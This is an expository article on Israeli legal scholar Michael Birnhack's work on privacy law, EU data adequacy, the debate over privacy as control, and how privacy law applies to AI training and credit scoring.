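# Michael Birnhack on privacy law, AI and surveillance

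## Birnhack's work and the Israeli law behind it

Michael Birnhack is an Israeli legal scholar and professor at Tel Aviv University who writes on privacy, data protection, surveillance, and copyright and its history. He studied law in Tel Aviv and wrote his doctorate on copyright and free speech at New York University. He began teaching at Haifa, where, according to the University of Haifa's *Prof. Michael Birnhack*, he co-founded the Center for Law and Technology with Niva Elkin-Koren. He moved to Tel Aviv in 2007 and later founded the Privacy Clinic, the first of its kind in Israel.

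In 2025 he published a defense of privacy-as-control, the view that privacy is a person's ability to decide whether, when, how and on what terms others get their data. A Hebrew article on privacy and artificial intelligence came out the same year. Both build on two decades of work on Israeli law.

Birnhack (2026) lists his books in his curriculum vitae. *Private Space* (2010), a 543-page book in Hebrew on privacy between law and technology, won a prize from the Israeli Political Science Association. *Constitutional Privacy* (2023) is also in Hebrew. He wrote two other books with Omri Rachum-Twaig, a practicing lawyer and his former doctoral student. *Informational Privacy* (2026) is in Hebrew, and *Privacy and Data Protection Law in Israel* is an English handbook first published in 2023, with a second edition in 2026.

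He also served several terms between 2004 and 2016 on the Public Council for the Protection of Privacy, an official advisory body, and chaired its legal committee from 2006 to 2009. From 2004 to 2007 he sat on the Justice Ministry committee under deputy attorney general Schoffman that reviewed Israel's data protection law. In 2006 and 2008 he worked as a subcontractor for the European Commission on whether that law was good enough for European data. In 2020 he testified in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on Covid tracking. He therefore knows Israeli privacy law from the inside, but he is not a disinterested observer, because he has had a hand in it.

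### Three kinds of privacy

The Privacy Protection Law of 1981 has two halves with different origins. Aridor Hershkovitz (2026) traces them through the Knesset's records in *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel*, a study for the Israel Democracy Institute. The government's 1980 bill dealt only with wrongs that one person does to another, such as rummaging through letters, eavesdropping or tailing someone. In committee, members worried that the bill ignored computers. An expert panel under the committee's chairman, David Glass, then produced ten sections on databases, which became Chapter B. The members had in mind a party canvasser's door-to-door survey, or a doctor updating a patient's record. Chapter B required organizations to register their databases, use the data only for the database's purpose, and let people inspect and correct the data held about them.

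Duties of this sort belong to the fair information practices, the shared rules behind most data protection laws. A Tel Aviv University (2024) paper on data protection officers traces them to non-binding texts of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to a Council of Europe convention, before the EU made them binding in a 1995 directive. For example, when a new member joins a gym, the gym tells her what it will do with her details (notice) and she agrees (consent). It asks about heart trouble but not about her religion, which it does not need to know (data minimization). It may use her answer to plan her training but may not sell it to an insurer (purpose limitation). She can ask to see her file (access) and make the gym fix a wrong date of birth (correction).

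Birnhack divides privacy into classical, informational and constitutional types, and he teaches this division in Tel Aviv University's course for data protection officers (*קורס ממוני הגנת הפרטיות*, 2026). The first half of the 1981 law covers classical privacy, which concerns the home, letters and the watching of people. Aridor Hershkovitz links it to the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who in 1890 defined privacy as a right to be let alone. Chapter B covers informational privacy, which concerns personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person.

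Constitutional privacy rests on the 1992 Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty. Israel has no single written constitution, and its Basic Laws largely serve as one. Section 7 protects privacy and the confidentiality of communications, and courts rely on it when they interpret the 1981 law, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* explains. Birnhack has used the term "constitutional privacy" in writing about police investigations and spyware. The three kinds of privacy overlap in practice. For example, a police officer who copies a suspect's phone reads private messages, acquires a large store of personal data and exercises the power of the state.

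### What Amendment 13 changed

Between 2007 and August 2024 the Knesset made no substantial change to the privacy law, though governments brought bills in 2011 and 2018. Aridor Hershkovitz remarks that the statute stayed fitted to the technology of 2007, the year of the first iPhone. The regulator, meanwhile, grew up outside the statute. The government set it up inside the Justice Ministry by a decision of 2006, renamed it the Privacy Protection Authority in 2017 and declared it independent in 2022. (The Authority's guidance on AI belongs to a later section.)

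Amendment 13 passed on 5 August 2024 and took effect on 14 August 2025. It established the Authority in statute and rewrote the basic definitions, which Dvash (2024) reviews individually in *Overview of Amendment No. 13 to the Israeli Privacy Law*. Personal data now means data about anyone who could be identified, directly or indirectly, with reasonable effort. A category of especially sensitive data includes health, genetics, biometric identifiers, criminal records and political opinions, as well as pay and financial activity, which are not on the equivalent list in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. The classification has less effect in Israel than under the GDPR, where it restricts when an organization may process the data at all. In Israel it affects whether the organization must notify the Authority or appoint an officer, and the size of the fine.

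The amendment strengthens enforcement. The Authority can now demand documents, enter business premises, impose fines, and ask a court to halt processing or order deletion. Individuals can claim up to 10,000 shekels (about $3,000) for certain breaches without proving harm. They also have seven years to sue instead of two, as the Library of Congress notes in *Israel* (2025). The Authority's powers are more limited over the police, the army and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, where each body is supervised by its own employee, who reports to its head and takes professional guidance from the Authority. During election periods, the Authority also needs approval from the chairman of an elections committee before it can act on a party's databases.

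The law's drafting also produces odd results. Most private companies no longer need to register their databases, but public bodies still do. Dvash gives the example of a civil servant who plans an awareness day and wants to list the participants in a spreadsheet. Read literally, the law requires her to apply for registration and then wait up to 60 days before creating it.

The amendment also requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer. The duty covers public bodies, data brokers with records on more than 10,000 people, companies whose main business involves systematic monitoring (such as mobile operators and search engines), and those that process sensitive data on a large scale (such as banks and hospitals). The officer trains staff, draws up a monitoring plan, helps people exercise their rights and reports to the chief executive. Dvash considers the role weaker than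 its European equivalent. The GDPR forbids employers to instruct officers on how to do the work or to dismiss them for doing it, and the Israeli text has no such protection. About a year after the amendment took effect, the Authority published its final interpretation of who must appoint an officer. According to the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, cloud providers and app operators that believe they are exempt must now at least document why.

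Detailed comparisons do not support the Library of Congress's description of the reform as bringing Israeli law into line with European standards. Dvash notes that the amendment added no new legal grounds for processing data and left the rights of data subjects (the people whom the data are about) largely unchanged. Aridor Hershkovitz is more critical, arguing that the Knesset widened what the law covers without updating what it permits and forbids, which leaves businesses less sure of their position and may even hurt privacy in practice. As a result, data processing has to rely more on consent in Israel than in Europe, where consent is one ground among several, so arguments about privacy as control have practical consequences in Israel.

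### Europe as the engine

Much of this reform followed from Israel's wish to keep receiving data from Europe, a kind of influence that Birnhack described early. Under Article 25 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, member states were to let personal data go to an outside country only if that country ensured an adequate level of protection. Birnhack (2008), in *The EU Data Protection Directive*, argued that this provision had turned the Directive into the main engine of an emerging global regime. A country that wants to trade in data with the EU has to offer protection the EU will accept, although the EU does not order it to legislate. Some American scholars had called the Directive "aggressive", but Birnhack preferred "soft legal globalization", meaning influence without coercion, abuse of political power or exploitation of anyone's ignorance.

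The factual part of this claim has held up well. South Korea, one of Aridor Hershkovitz's examples, amended its privacy law in 2020 to win European recognition. The word "soft" is more debatable. The EU is Israel's largest trading partner in most years, while Israel ranks about 25th among the EU's, so Israel is free to refuse but would suffer serious economic harm if it did. Whether that counts as coercion depends partly on how the word is defined.

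Under Article 45 of the GDPR, which replaced the Directive, the European Commission decides for each country whether it protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining data adequacy*). If the Commission issues an adequacy decision for Israel, an Israeli company can receive a French customer's records much as a German company would. Otherwise, the company has to arrange its own safeguards, typically by contract.

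The European Commission issued its adequacy decision for Israel on 31 January 2011. IAPP's *ISRAEL — EU confirms Israel's adequacy* (2011) lists among the Commission's grounds the semi-constitutional status of privacy under the Basic Law and the similarity between the 1981 law and the Directive. The decision covered only automated transfers and automated processing.

Later events fit the engine thesis less neatly. The Schoffman committee had reported in 2007, yet the Knesset passed no general reform for thirteen years after the adequacy decision. Dvash blames political instability. On this record, adequacy moved Israeli legislators rather little once Israel had it, and reform picked up only when Israel stood to lose it. Israel had promised the EU that it would write the regulator's status into statute but had not done so, and the government's 2022 decision on the Authority's independence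 was a substitute.

In 2023 the Knesset approved special regulations for data transferred from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). They give stronger rights to everyone in a database that contains such data. If a Tel Aviv hotel stores bookings from a German travel agency alongside those of its Israeli guests, it must give all of them the stronger rights. A dentist with only local patients only has to give them the older, more limited rights.

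In January 2024 the Commission confirmed the status of Israel and ten other countries and territories, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission finds that EU personal data flows can continue* reports. According to the law firm Gornitzky, the Commission credited the 2023 regulations and the 2017 data security rules, and saw pending legislation as a way to make the protections more secure.

That April, in *Israel's EU adequacy status renewed*, Birnhack called the decision "a surprise and a relief". It was an economic relief because tourism, medical services for foreign patients, education and high tech all depend on European data. He was surprised because the gaps between Israeli law and the GDPR were, in his words, "quite substantial". His view of the gaps carries weight because he had worked on the Commission's original assessment. The Israeli lawyer Dan Or-Hof, interviewed for IAPP's *European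 Commission upholds 11 adequacy decisions*, also saw "considerable gaps", but added that Israeli law has provisions, especially on cybersecurity, that the GDPR lacks. Either the "essentially equivalent" standard allows large differences, or the Commission applied it leniently to Israel.

A coalition of 17 civil society groups took the second view. In an open letter of April 2024, summarized in Statewatch's *EU Israel data agreement rings alarm bells* (2024), they objected to Israel's surveillance practices, its treatment of data sent on to the occupied Palestinian territories and the Commission's procedure, among other things. They wrote again in June 2025, but the Commission declined to reopen the matter. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly (*European Commission ignores calls to reassess Israel data adequacy*) that the Commission's job was to look at data passing from commercial bodies in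 the EU to commercial bodies abroad. The groups reply that European law also requires the Commission to consider a country's human rights record and what data its intelligence services can access. Birnhack is not known to have commented on the letters.

The latest Commission statement found dates from mid-2025. An adequacy decision stands until the Commission amends, suspends or repeals it, so Israel very probably still has adequacy status in late 2026, though this is unconfirmed.

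### A profession ahead of the law

Adequacy influences governments, while "The Brussels Effect(s) and the Rise of a Privacy Profession" (2025), which Birnhack wrote with Guy Mundlak, examines what European law does inside organizations. "Brussels Effect" is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the EU's power to shape rules worldwide by regulating its own market. It takes two forms, in which either governments copy European law or companies adopt European standards on their own because they want European business.

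Tel Aviv University's *The Emergence of a New Profession* sets out the research plan. Mundlak and Birnhack intended to map the people working as data protection officers in Israel, both inside organizations and as outside consultants, and then hold semi-structured interviews with them and with regulators, lawyers and accountants. The plan treats the officers as "transmitters of ideas" from the regulatory world into an organization's daily work. It doesn't give the number of planned interviews, and no figure for the final sample has been found. Such interviews can show how and why firms changed their practices, but they are a poor way to estimate how many firms did so.

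In 2024, Birnhack singled out the finding that larger Israeli businesses had voluntarily adopted GDPR-style policies and practices. He concluded that adequacy matters most to small and medium businesses, because the large ones "have already taken care of themselves".

This adds to the simpler claim that European rules spread abroad, and helps explain the years after 2011. Israeli statutes showed very little European influence in that period, but large companies were importing European practice through the people they hired. The research project and a training course for data protection officers that Birnhack co-founded both began in 2020, five years before Amendment 13's duty to appoint such officers took effect.

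Voluntary appointments seem to have fallen well short of covering the whole economy. CTech, reporting on the new profession, argues that market forces and goodwill were not enough and that legislation was needed. It quotes Alon Bachar, a former head of the Authority, on the profession's sudden need for 2,000 people within a year. Birnhack has a stake in the matter, since the 48-hour course he now directs with Rachum-Twaig trains such officers under the Authority's sponsorship. A company that hires an officer to avoid a fine may have no reason to listen to her, unlike one that wants European customers, and Israeli law does little to protect her if she insists. Since 2024, one of Birnhack's master's students has been studying how the amendment works in practice.

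## Privacy as control over personal data

Privacy-as-control goes back to the American legal scholar Alan Westin and his book *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). Legislators in many countries took up the idea, and most privacy laws now try to give people control over their personal data, largely through notice and consent. A growing number of scholars, many of them American, think this approach has failed and lawmakers should abandon it.

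### The case against control

Part of the problem is that privacy policies take too long to read. *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy* (Cofone, 2024) cites a calculation by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that an average person would need 244 hours, or six full working weeks, to read the policy of every website and app she uses in a year. It also cites a study in which fewer than 5 percent of people read the policies, and reports that simpler wording does not help people understand them better or choose differently. A company therefore gains no customers by writing a protective policy.

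Reading the policies wouldn't solve the problem. Someone who signs up for a phone plan without reading the terms still knows that she is basically paying for phone service. But Cofone points out that when she hands over personal data, she doesn't know what she is giving up. She can usually do nothing except agree, the company can change its policy later, and her data may end up with brokers she has never heard of.

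Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, used to call for more privacy settings but had changed his mind by the time he wrote *The Case Against Idealising Control* (2018). He argues that users can only choose among the buttons a company has designed, so the design steers the result even when the company acts in good faith. Adding more buttons makes things worse, because users then have to manage settings on dozens of apps, and companies can treat inaction as agreement. He also doubts that millions of separate choices add up to a good result for society. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*, he complained that his relatives keep taking DNA tests, which also reveal information about him, although he begs them not to.

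Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI*, go further and argue that offering people control can do harm. Consent has moral force, so a click on "I agree" makes collecting data look legitimate. When the data later turns up somewhere unwelcome, people often blame themselves, much as Franz Kafka's characters submit to authorities that haven't forced them to. They think banning deceptive design would not be enough, because people given control over their data "will give it right back."

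Critics of the control model would rather have the law limit what organizations may do with data, even when people have consented. Hartzog's examples include a ban on facial recognition and a duty of loyalty for companies that hold people's data. He compares this with product liability law, which doesn't leave the safety of a product to each buyer's judgment. But this approach requires someone to decide what is good for everybody else. Hartzog admits that wariness of policymakers is one of the better features of the control model, and he would let people make their own choices beyond a basic level of protection.

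### Birnhack's reply

In a draft of *In Defense of Privacy-As-Control (Properly Understood)*, Birnhack (2023) joked that an American audience of privacy scholars rolls its eyes at the idea of control, while a European one nods. He posted the finished article in 2025, and the journal *Jurimetrics* lists it under 2026. He accepts much of the evidence cited by critics of privacy as control, including that people have little control in practice, especially over companies that depend on data, but he disagrees with the conclusions they draw from it.

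Birnhack thinks the critics have reduced control to notice and consent. *Medical Data and Privacy in a Complex Technological Setting* (Birnhack, 2026) restates the argument in Hebrew and draws on cases in which nobody clicks to consent. In one, someone put up posters near an Israeli social worker's home with her photograph, her address, a skull and offensive text. The court treated this as harassment that damaged her control over her private space. A theory of privacy has to explain such cases too, and the failure of cookie banners is irrelevant to them.

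He also objects to abandoning notice along with consent. Few users read privacy policies, but regulators, journalists and class-action lawyers do, and a user who finds something alarming can tell her friends. Writing the policy also makes a well-run organization consider what it collects and why. Cofone's account of American practice partly supports this view, since the Federal Trade Commission punishes companies that break the promises in their policies, although it has little to enforce when a policy promises little.

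Birnhack also argues that critics take a mistaken step from "is" to "ought" when they conclude from the failure of consent that control is the wrong ideal. People often fail to get a fair trial, but nobody concludes that trials needn't be fair. This argument works against anyone who reasons only from past failures, but Hartzog makes a stronger claim. He says that real control over data is impossible when companies design the choices and people have only 24 hours in a day. If he is right, lawmakers have good reason to aim at something else, so Birnhack has to show that some worthwhile form of control is achievable.

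Birnhack disputes the charge that privacy as control is individualistic. He argues that control has always concerned a person's relations with others and can serve society's interests as well as her own. Those interests can still conflict. When Hartzog's relatives exercise control over their DNA, they reduce his control over information about him, and the ideal of control alone doesn't settle whose choice should prevail.

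### What control is for

Birnhack finds the reasons for protecting privacy in older theories rather than in control, and arranges them in concentric circles, each containing the ones inside it. The individual is at the center and needs a physical or mental space where nobody watches her or demands explanations. The next circle covers social interactions. For example, a patient who trusts her doctor to keep a secret will mention an embarrassing symptom and get better treatment. In the community circle, privacy lets people spend time apart as well as together, and in the outermost circle it limits the power of the state.

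Each circle contains the inner ones, so a person keeps her own privacy inside a relationship. Birnhack cites an Israeli Supreme Court case about a separating couple, in which the court recognized the wife's right to stop her husband from entering their jointly owned home and photographing her with another man. Arguments for privacy in an outer circle don't apply to the inner ones. For example, arguments about checks on government have no bearing on two neighbors whose balconies face each other six meters apart.

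Birnhack says these reasons have control in common, and he calls it privacy's "family name". The phrase adapts Daniel Solove, who had used Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to describe privacy as many related things. Birnhack thinks these things have more in common than Solove allowed. Treating control as the shared element lets a judge ask whether someone has lost control over her personal data, and then whether the law justifies the loss, without first choosing among philosophies of privacy.

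Other scholars define privacy in terms of access, meaning how far other people can reach someone or learn about her. A castaway on a desert island has perfect privacy in this sense, but she has nobody to assert a right against. Birnhack (2019), in *A Process-Based Approach to Informational Privacy*, treats control as a way of putting the reasons for privacy into practice, and lists protection from unwanted access among those reasons. Access and control differ when someone willingly tells a friend a secret, because the friend gains more access to her even though she has exercised control.

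Control does not mean ownership, either. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, proposed in 1999 that people should have property rights in their data, and Birnhack (2013), in *S-M-L-XL Data*, noted that the proposal drew criticism. In his 2026 article, Birnhack quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who compares "my" in "my information" to "my" in "my body" rather than "my car". An owner who sells a car can lose all say over it, but Birnhack wants a patient to keep some say over her medical records wherever they go.

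Helen Nissenbaum's theory, contextual integrity, is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the idea of privacy as control. She holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Applying the theory means identifying the setting, the kind of information, its subjects, senders and recipients, and the terms on which it is shared. If a new technology changes these flows, that is a warning sign. For instance, runners record their exercise on a fitness tracker for their own benefit, and the data then reaches an insurer that marks some of them as risky customers.

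Birnhack argues that control can supply a normative element missing from Nissenbaum's framework. If insurers used tracker data for long enough, people would come to expect it, and a test based on existing norms might no longer identify the problem. Asking whether the runner had any say would still reveal it. But Nissenbaum does judge norms as well as describe them. She accepts that doctors must report contagious diseases, even though this departs from medical confidentiality, because reporting supports the values of health care. Control is less helpful here because the duty exists so that a patient can't veto the report. Birnhack can call this a justified loss of control, but something other than control has to justify it.

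### One user after sign-up

Birnhack responds to critics who call control over personal data impossible by arguing that control lasts after the data are first collected, which he calls continuous control. He argues that the law creates data meeting points, where people encounter their data again and can act on them. For example, a hypothetical user might install a sleep-tracking app and tap "agree" without reading the policy, as the critics would predict. On his view, she could still exercise control at a later meeting point.

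Six months later, a friend mentions that sleep apps sometimes share data with insurers. Noa now has a specific worry, so she asks the company for her file. She is better placed than she was at sign-up, because she can see what the company holds instead of guessing what it might do. The file wrongly lists her as a night-shift worker, and she asks for a correction. Israeli law gives her the right to see her data and to request corrections.

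The correction also helps answer a criticism that Daniel Susser makes in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship*. He agrees that people value a say in how others know them, but thinks control theorists wrongly assume that people exercise it merely by limiting access to information. Noa's correction changed what the company believes about her without hiding anything.

Noa then decides to leave. A user in Europe could withdraw her consent and, in many cases, have her data deleted. As Birnhack points out, Israeli law so far gives Noa no general right to do either, although the 2023 regulations may help her if the company also stores records from Europe. Continuous control is therefore partly a proposal for reform in Israel.

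Even with every European right, Noa would face a version of the critics' problem. She may have forty apps, and she can't send a request to a data broker whose name she doesn't know. Reading the answers would also take time. When the journalist Judith Duportail asked the dating app Tinder for her data, she received 800 pages. In the 2019 article, Birnhack cites her request as rare enough to make the news and admits that "hardly anyone" uses the right of access. In 2026 he concedes that users neither read policies nor realize they have some control, citing Ella Corren's 2024 study of how people use such rights in practice.

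Software could do some of the work. *Automating privacy decisions* (2023) surveys tools that help people give consent, set permissions or object to the use of their data. These tools would save Noa time, but Hartzog's complaint would still apply if companies decided which options the tools could choose from.

Much of what Birnhack counts as control requires nothing from Noa. Purpose limitation and data minimization bind the company whether or not she reads its policy, and a regulator checks that the company complies. This is the most convincing part of his answer, because these rules protect people who never file a request. It also brings him close to opponents such as Hartzog, who would keep rights of access and deletion and wants lawmakers to get serious about purpose limitation.

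The two approaches still differ over risky services that people want. If Noa understood the risks of a face-scanning app and chose it anyway, Hartzog's approach could justify banning it, while an ideal of control would not easily do so. Tying purpose limitation to her choice holds the company only to what she accepted, which protects her very little if the purpose was broad and she never read it.

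Zeitouni (2026), in *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, a response to Cofone, helps clarify what remains in dispute. She separates the failure of notice and choice from two other, distinct claims: that nobody can manage their own privacy in today's digital environment, and that control should not be a central value at all. Continuous control is a fair answer to the first and last of these points, but it helps with self-management only to the extent that the rules work without the user having to act.

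Zeitouni would keep control as an ongoing negotiation of boundaries, combined with system-wide protections, partly because people need to feel in control to develop a sense of self. But Hartzog accuses companies of offering people exactly that feeling. Birnhack notes that social networks give users control over what other users see, which hides how little control they have over the platform. Bougiakiotis, in *The Case for Control Without Consent in Data Privacy Law*, thinks both defenders and critics of consent miss the point, and would separate control from consent.

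### What the holders of data should ask

The 2019 article applies the same thinking to organizations. Birnhack wants them to start by following the data through a project. They should ask who creates the data, who collects it, how the collectors process and secure it, who else receives it and for what purpose, when it expires, and who makes each of these decisions. At every step they should also ask what control the data subject has. Only then should they weigh privacy against the project's benefits and choose the least intrusive way of getting those benefits. Birnhack writes that he starts with the details, whereas Nissenbaum starts with the broader picture.

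Medical research shows why the order matters. One team used British data and the records of 606,403 members of Maccabi, an Israeli health fund, to develop an algorithm that could detect half of colorectal cancers from blood tests three to six months before diagnosis. The ethics committees waived consent because the researchers worked with existing records and had removed the patients' identities. Birnhack thinks such work can save many lives but notes that the published article doesn't mention privacy.

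To see how common this was, he searched the medical database PubMed in January 2018 and found 53 studies that met his criteria. The smallest used 5,469 records and the largest used two billion search queries. Eleven of the articles did not mention ethical approval. Nineteen did not mention consent, and another thirteen said it was not obtained because the study was retrospective or the requirement had been waived. Twenty reported using de-identified data. In one American study, data described as "without patient identifiers" still included each patient's age, sex, zip code, pacemaker model and date of implantation. Some researchers may have obtained approval or consent without reporting it.

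Birnhack objects that removing names doesn't undo the earlier step of taking someone's record without asking. For him, the harm is in that step, which treats a person as a source of data, even if nothing ever leaks. The researchers never meet the patients, but the health funds do, so the funds are responsible for creating a meeting point. He wants patients to hear about the research and give permission, even when the data will be anonymous.

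The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, whom Birnhack cites, argues instead that consent is unnecessary and that people have a duty to share health data. The GDPR takes a middle course and treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards. The disagreement depends on what counts as harm. If the harm is exposure, good anonymization removes most of it, but anonymization doesn't help if the harm is not being asked. Asking is also difficult, because a request to Maccabi's roughly two million members could easily become another form that people don't read.

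### Websites and programmers

*Does Law Matter Online?* (2011), which Birnhack wrote with Niva Elkin-Koren, examined well over a thousand active Israeli websites, using data from 2003 and 2006, and found that only a small minority complied with the country's privacy law. Critics can take this as proof that notice and consent don't work. It also supports Birnhack, because a rule that most sites ignored was never properly tested. Birnhack writes in 2026 that the regulator at the time of the study's data spent most of its resources on registering databases instead of on people's rights.

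These figures are twenty years old, and no later count of the same kind has turned up. The newer evidence is indirect. Many larger Israeli businesses now have European-style privacy policies, but that doesn't show that a user like Noa can get her file.

That depends on the people who write the software. The GDPR requires privacy by design, which means building protection into a system as it is designed. For *Privacy by Designers* (2018), Irit Hadar, Birnhack and colleagues interviewed 27 software developers in depth. The developers tended to talk about privacy in the vocabulary of data security, and thought mainly of threats from outside the organization. The attitude of their workplace also strongly influenced what they did. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common this outlook is, but a developer who shares it will encrypt Noa's sleep records against hackers and may never consider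 that she could want to see them, correct them or keep them from the company itself.

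## Whether privacy law can handle AI

A theory about control over one's own data applies more easily to a sleep app that keeps a file on its user than to an AI system that can also judge her by what it has learned from other people's files. Birnhack nevertheless concludes in *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that privacy laws are "by and large prepared to handle AI challenges."

That line comes from the English abstract, and the Hebrew text is more cautious. There Birnhack writes that *advanced* privacy laws, chiefly the GDPR, provide reasonable tools for handling a good part of the problem. He adds that some issues still need solutions, and that having the tools doesn't guarantee anyone will use them properly. He thinks Israel's privacy law still has some way to go before it is adequate.

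Birnhack provisionally defines AI as an umbrella term for ways of processing data, including personal data, that use machine learning on very large datasets to find general patterns nobody had identified before, then apply them to a particular person. A credit model fits this definition well. Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of 200,000 past borrowers to learn which combinations of income, spending and late payments tend to come before a default. When Tamar applies for a loan, the bank compares her details with these patterns and gets a probability that she will repay. She didn't give the bank this number, and it isn't a banker's opinion of her.

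Birnhack follows the data from collection to use, because a harm done at the start can be invisible by the end.

### Collecting the borrowers' records

The bank has to begin with notice and consent. AI worsens the known weaknesses of both because the public understands the technology poorly and developers often don't know what they will later use it for. Birnhack looked at how large companies word their policies. Until early March 2024, Google's policy mentioned using public information to help train its AI models. In the version he read later that month, Google said it might collect public information but didn't give a purpose. OpenAI let European users keep their data out of training only after Italy's regulator demanded it.

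Privacy law deals with AI mainly through transparency. Under the GDPR, people can get meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and they have a qualified right not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that estimating the probability that someone will repay a loan can itself be such a decision. But a German court let people see only the data behind their credit rating, not the formula. Birnhack also doubts that a bank could always explain the result, since people use these systems to find what they can't see for themselves. He thinks the old problems of notice and consent have grown, but that the law has relevant tools.

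Those tools are mostly European. In 2020 he wrote that Israeli law lacked the GDPR's rights concerning profiling, and Amendment 13 left people's rights largely as they were. (Israel also has a credit data statute from 2016, which he sets aside to discuss the general principles.)

Purpose limitation and data minimization are harder to apply. The bank collected the records to manage loans, and training a model is a different purpose. Birnhack points out that "training the machine" describes a technique and gives little information about the purpose. If the bank can't say what it is looking for, nobody can tell whether it has collected too much. He considers this a major difficulty, though one that lawyers already knew from big data. He wants companies to state the purpose when it is clear, as in detecting stolen credit cards, and otherwise to admit that it isn't and perhaps ask for consent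 in stages, as medical researchers do. Such an admission is better than a vague notice, but it gives a borrower little to judge, and without a clear purpose there is little to enforce.

Birnhack is firmer about scraping, the automated copying of data from websites, and would forbid general scraping without consent. In his view, someone who posts a photo for twenty Facebook friends, all of whom he knows, hasn't abandoned it to anyone who wants to train a machine. Purpose limitation gives a usable answer here, at least in countries that follow the European model. South Korea's regulator applied it against a company that had taken about ten billion messages from a popular chat service to build a chatbot.

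In Birnhack's view, removing all names before training doesn't exempt the bank from privacy law, even if the finished model identifies nobody. He thinks the bank should ask people first, as with medical records. Anonymity can also fail, because researchers have found ways to recover training data from a model's output.

Suppose, though, that all 200,000 borrowers agreed to have a model trained on their records. Even if Tamar refused to let anyone train on hers, the bank could still use that model to score her. Birnhack compares this to genetic testing, which raised the same difficulty for Hartzog and his relatives. He sees no simple solution "except perhaps" general regulatory intervention. This is a significant concession, because Tamar's control over her own records would not change what the model learned from other people's.

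### Judging the applicant

Whether Tamar can see or challenge her score depends partly on whether it is her personal data. Birnhack looks for an answer in an older dispute about firms that test job applicants. In 2012 Israel's database registrar told these firms to give applicants the assessments they sent to employers. A court settlement later let the firms withhold their analysis of how well an applicant suited the job, as long as they disclosed the data and their reading of the applicant's traits.

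From this he draws a tentative distinction. Tamar's financial details are personal data, and so is a score that a machine produces and presents as objective. If a bank officer adds her own judgment, the result may not be personal data. He leaves the issue open. Oddly, human involvement, which European law treats as a protection for the applicant, would then reduce what she is entitled to see. The distinction also seems hard to reconcile with Amendment 13's broad definition of personal data, since an officer's opinion of Tamar is surely about her.

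A prediction can also be unfair when every fact behind it is correct. Birnhack draws on the American legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen's idea that people who know only one thing about someone may judge her by that alone. A credit model might similarly treat Tamar as just another person who changed jobs twice in a year. The bank could collect more data to get a fuller picture, but doing so without her consent would further invade her privacy.

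Birnhack finds no explicit rule on this in the law and relies on the core of the right to privacy and its link to human dignity. He describes but doesn't adopt Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's proposal for a new right to reasonable inferences, which would require companies to justify predictions with serious consequences. This is the weakest part of his case that the law is prepared, because a right to correct errors doesn't help Tamar much if her file has no errors.

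### Familiar problems, old assumptions

Birnhack ends most stages of the analysis by observing that the problem is not new. That is a good argument against replacing privacy law entirely, but a familiar problem may still be unsolved. He acknowledges that existing law lacks satisfactory answers to some of these challenges.

In 2025 Birnhack called purpose limitation technology-neutral and saw no obstacle to applying it to AI. His earlier work gives another reason for caution. In *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* (2012), he argued that a statute can rest on assumptions about a technology without naming it, and that Europe's supposedly technology-neutral 1995 Directive did so.

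The two positions are compatible if the principle is neutral and the detailed rules contain the assumptions. Birnhack comes close to saying this when he notes that the law aims to be neutral but took shape before AI. The problems he lists show which assumptions are under strain. The rules work best when a company collects data directly from a person, knows why it wants them, and later uses them on that same person. But a scraper collects data without dealing with the person, a developer may not know the purpose, and the bank applies other borrowers' data to Tamar. Under Birnhack's 2012 method, a court may need to do more in these situations than interpret the old rule generously. He identifies the same problems in the 2025 article but is more optimistic about how far interpretation will go.

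### Why power comes first

Birnhack traces all these challenges to the imbalance of power between companies and individuals. Companies start the process, design the system and write the notices. People can hardly avoid giving them data when their payments, messages and medical devices are all digital. AI increases the companies' demand for data, which he compares to an addiction, and lets them learn things about people that nobody could learn before.

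This explains how he can think the law is largely prepared and still worry. Most of his tools work only if someone uses them against a stronger party. Tamar may have a right to an explanation, but she needs the loan, and the bank can wait longer than she can.

To reduce the imbalance, Birnhack proposes class actions and meaningful enforcement powers for regulators. The first Israeli suit over AI and privacy, a class action against Microsoft, began in May 2024. He also supports the GDPR's organizational duties, such as assessing a system's effects on privacy before introducing it, and would ban some uses in advance, such as biometric cameras in public places. In 2020 he also endorsed the American scholar Jack Balkin's idea that companies holding personal data owe a duty of trust to the people the data is about. This duty resembles the duty of loyalty that Hartzog favors, but Birnhack doesn't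 return to Balkin's idea in the conclusion of the AI article.

These measures would make it easier to punish companies that break the rules, but they would not make the companies smaller or give Tamar another lender that asks for less data. Israel has adopted some of what Birnhack wanted through Amendment 13, which gave the Privacy Protection Authority power to impose fines. The next few years should show how much enforcement alone can do.

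### Solove and the state of existing law

Solove, in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025), seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that existing privacy law "falls far short" of solving the problems AI creates. But both he and Birnhack regard most of these problems as variations on old ones. Solove warns against "AI exceptionalism", which treats AI's privacy issues as so unusual that they need separate handling, and he thinks a properly designed privacy law would do much to solve them. Birnhack cites him as an ally on this point.

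Birnhack and Solove differ partly because they have different laws in mind. Birnhack assesses the principles of the most advanced statutes, while Solove assesses privacy laws as they stand, including the narrow American ones. They could both be right if the GDPR is a decent start but most people don't have even that level of protection.

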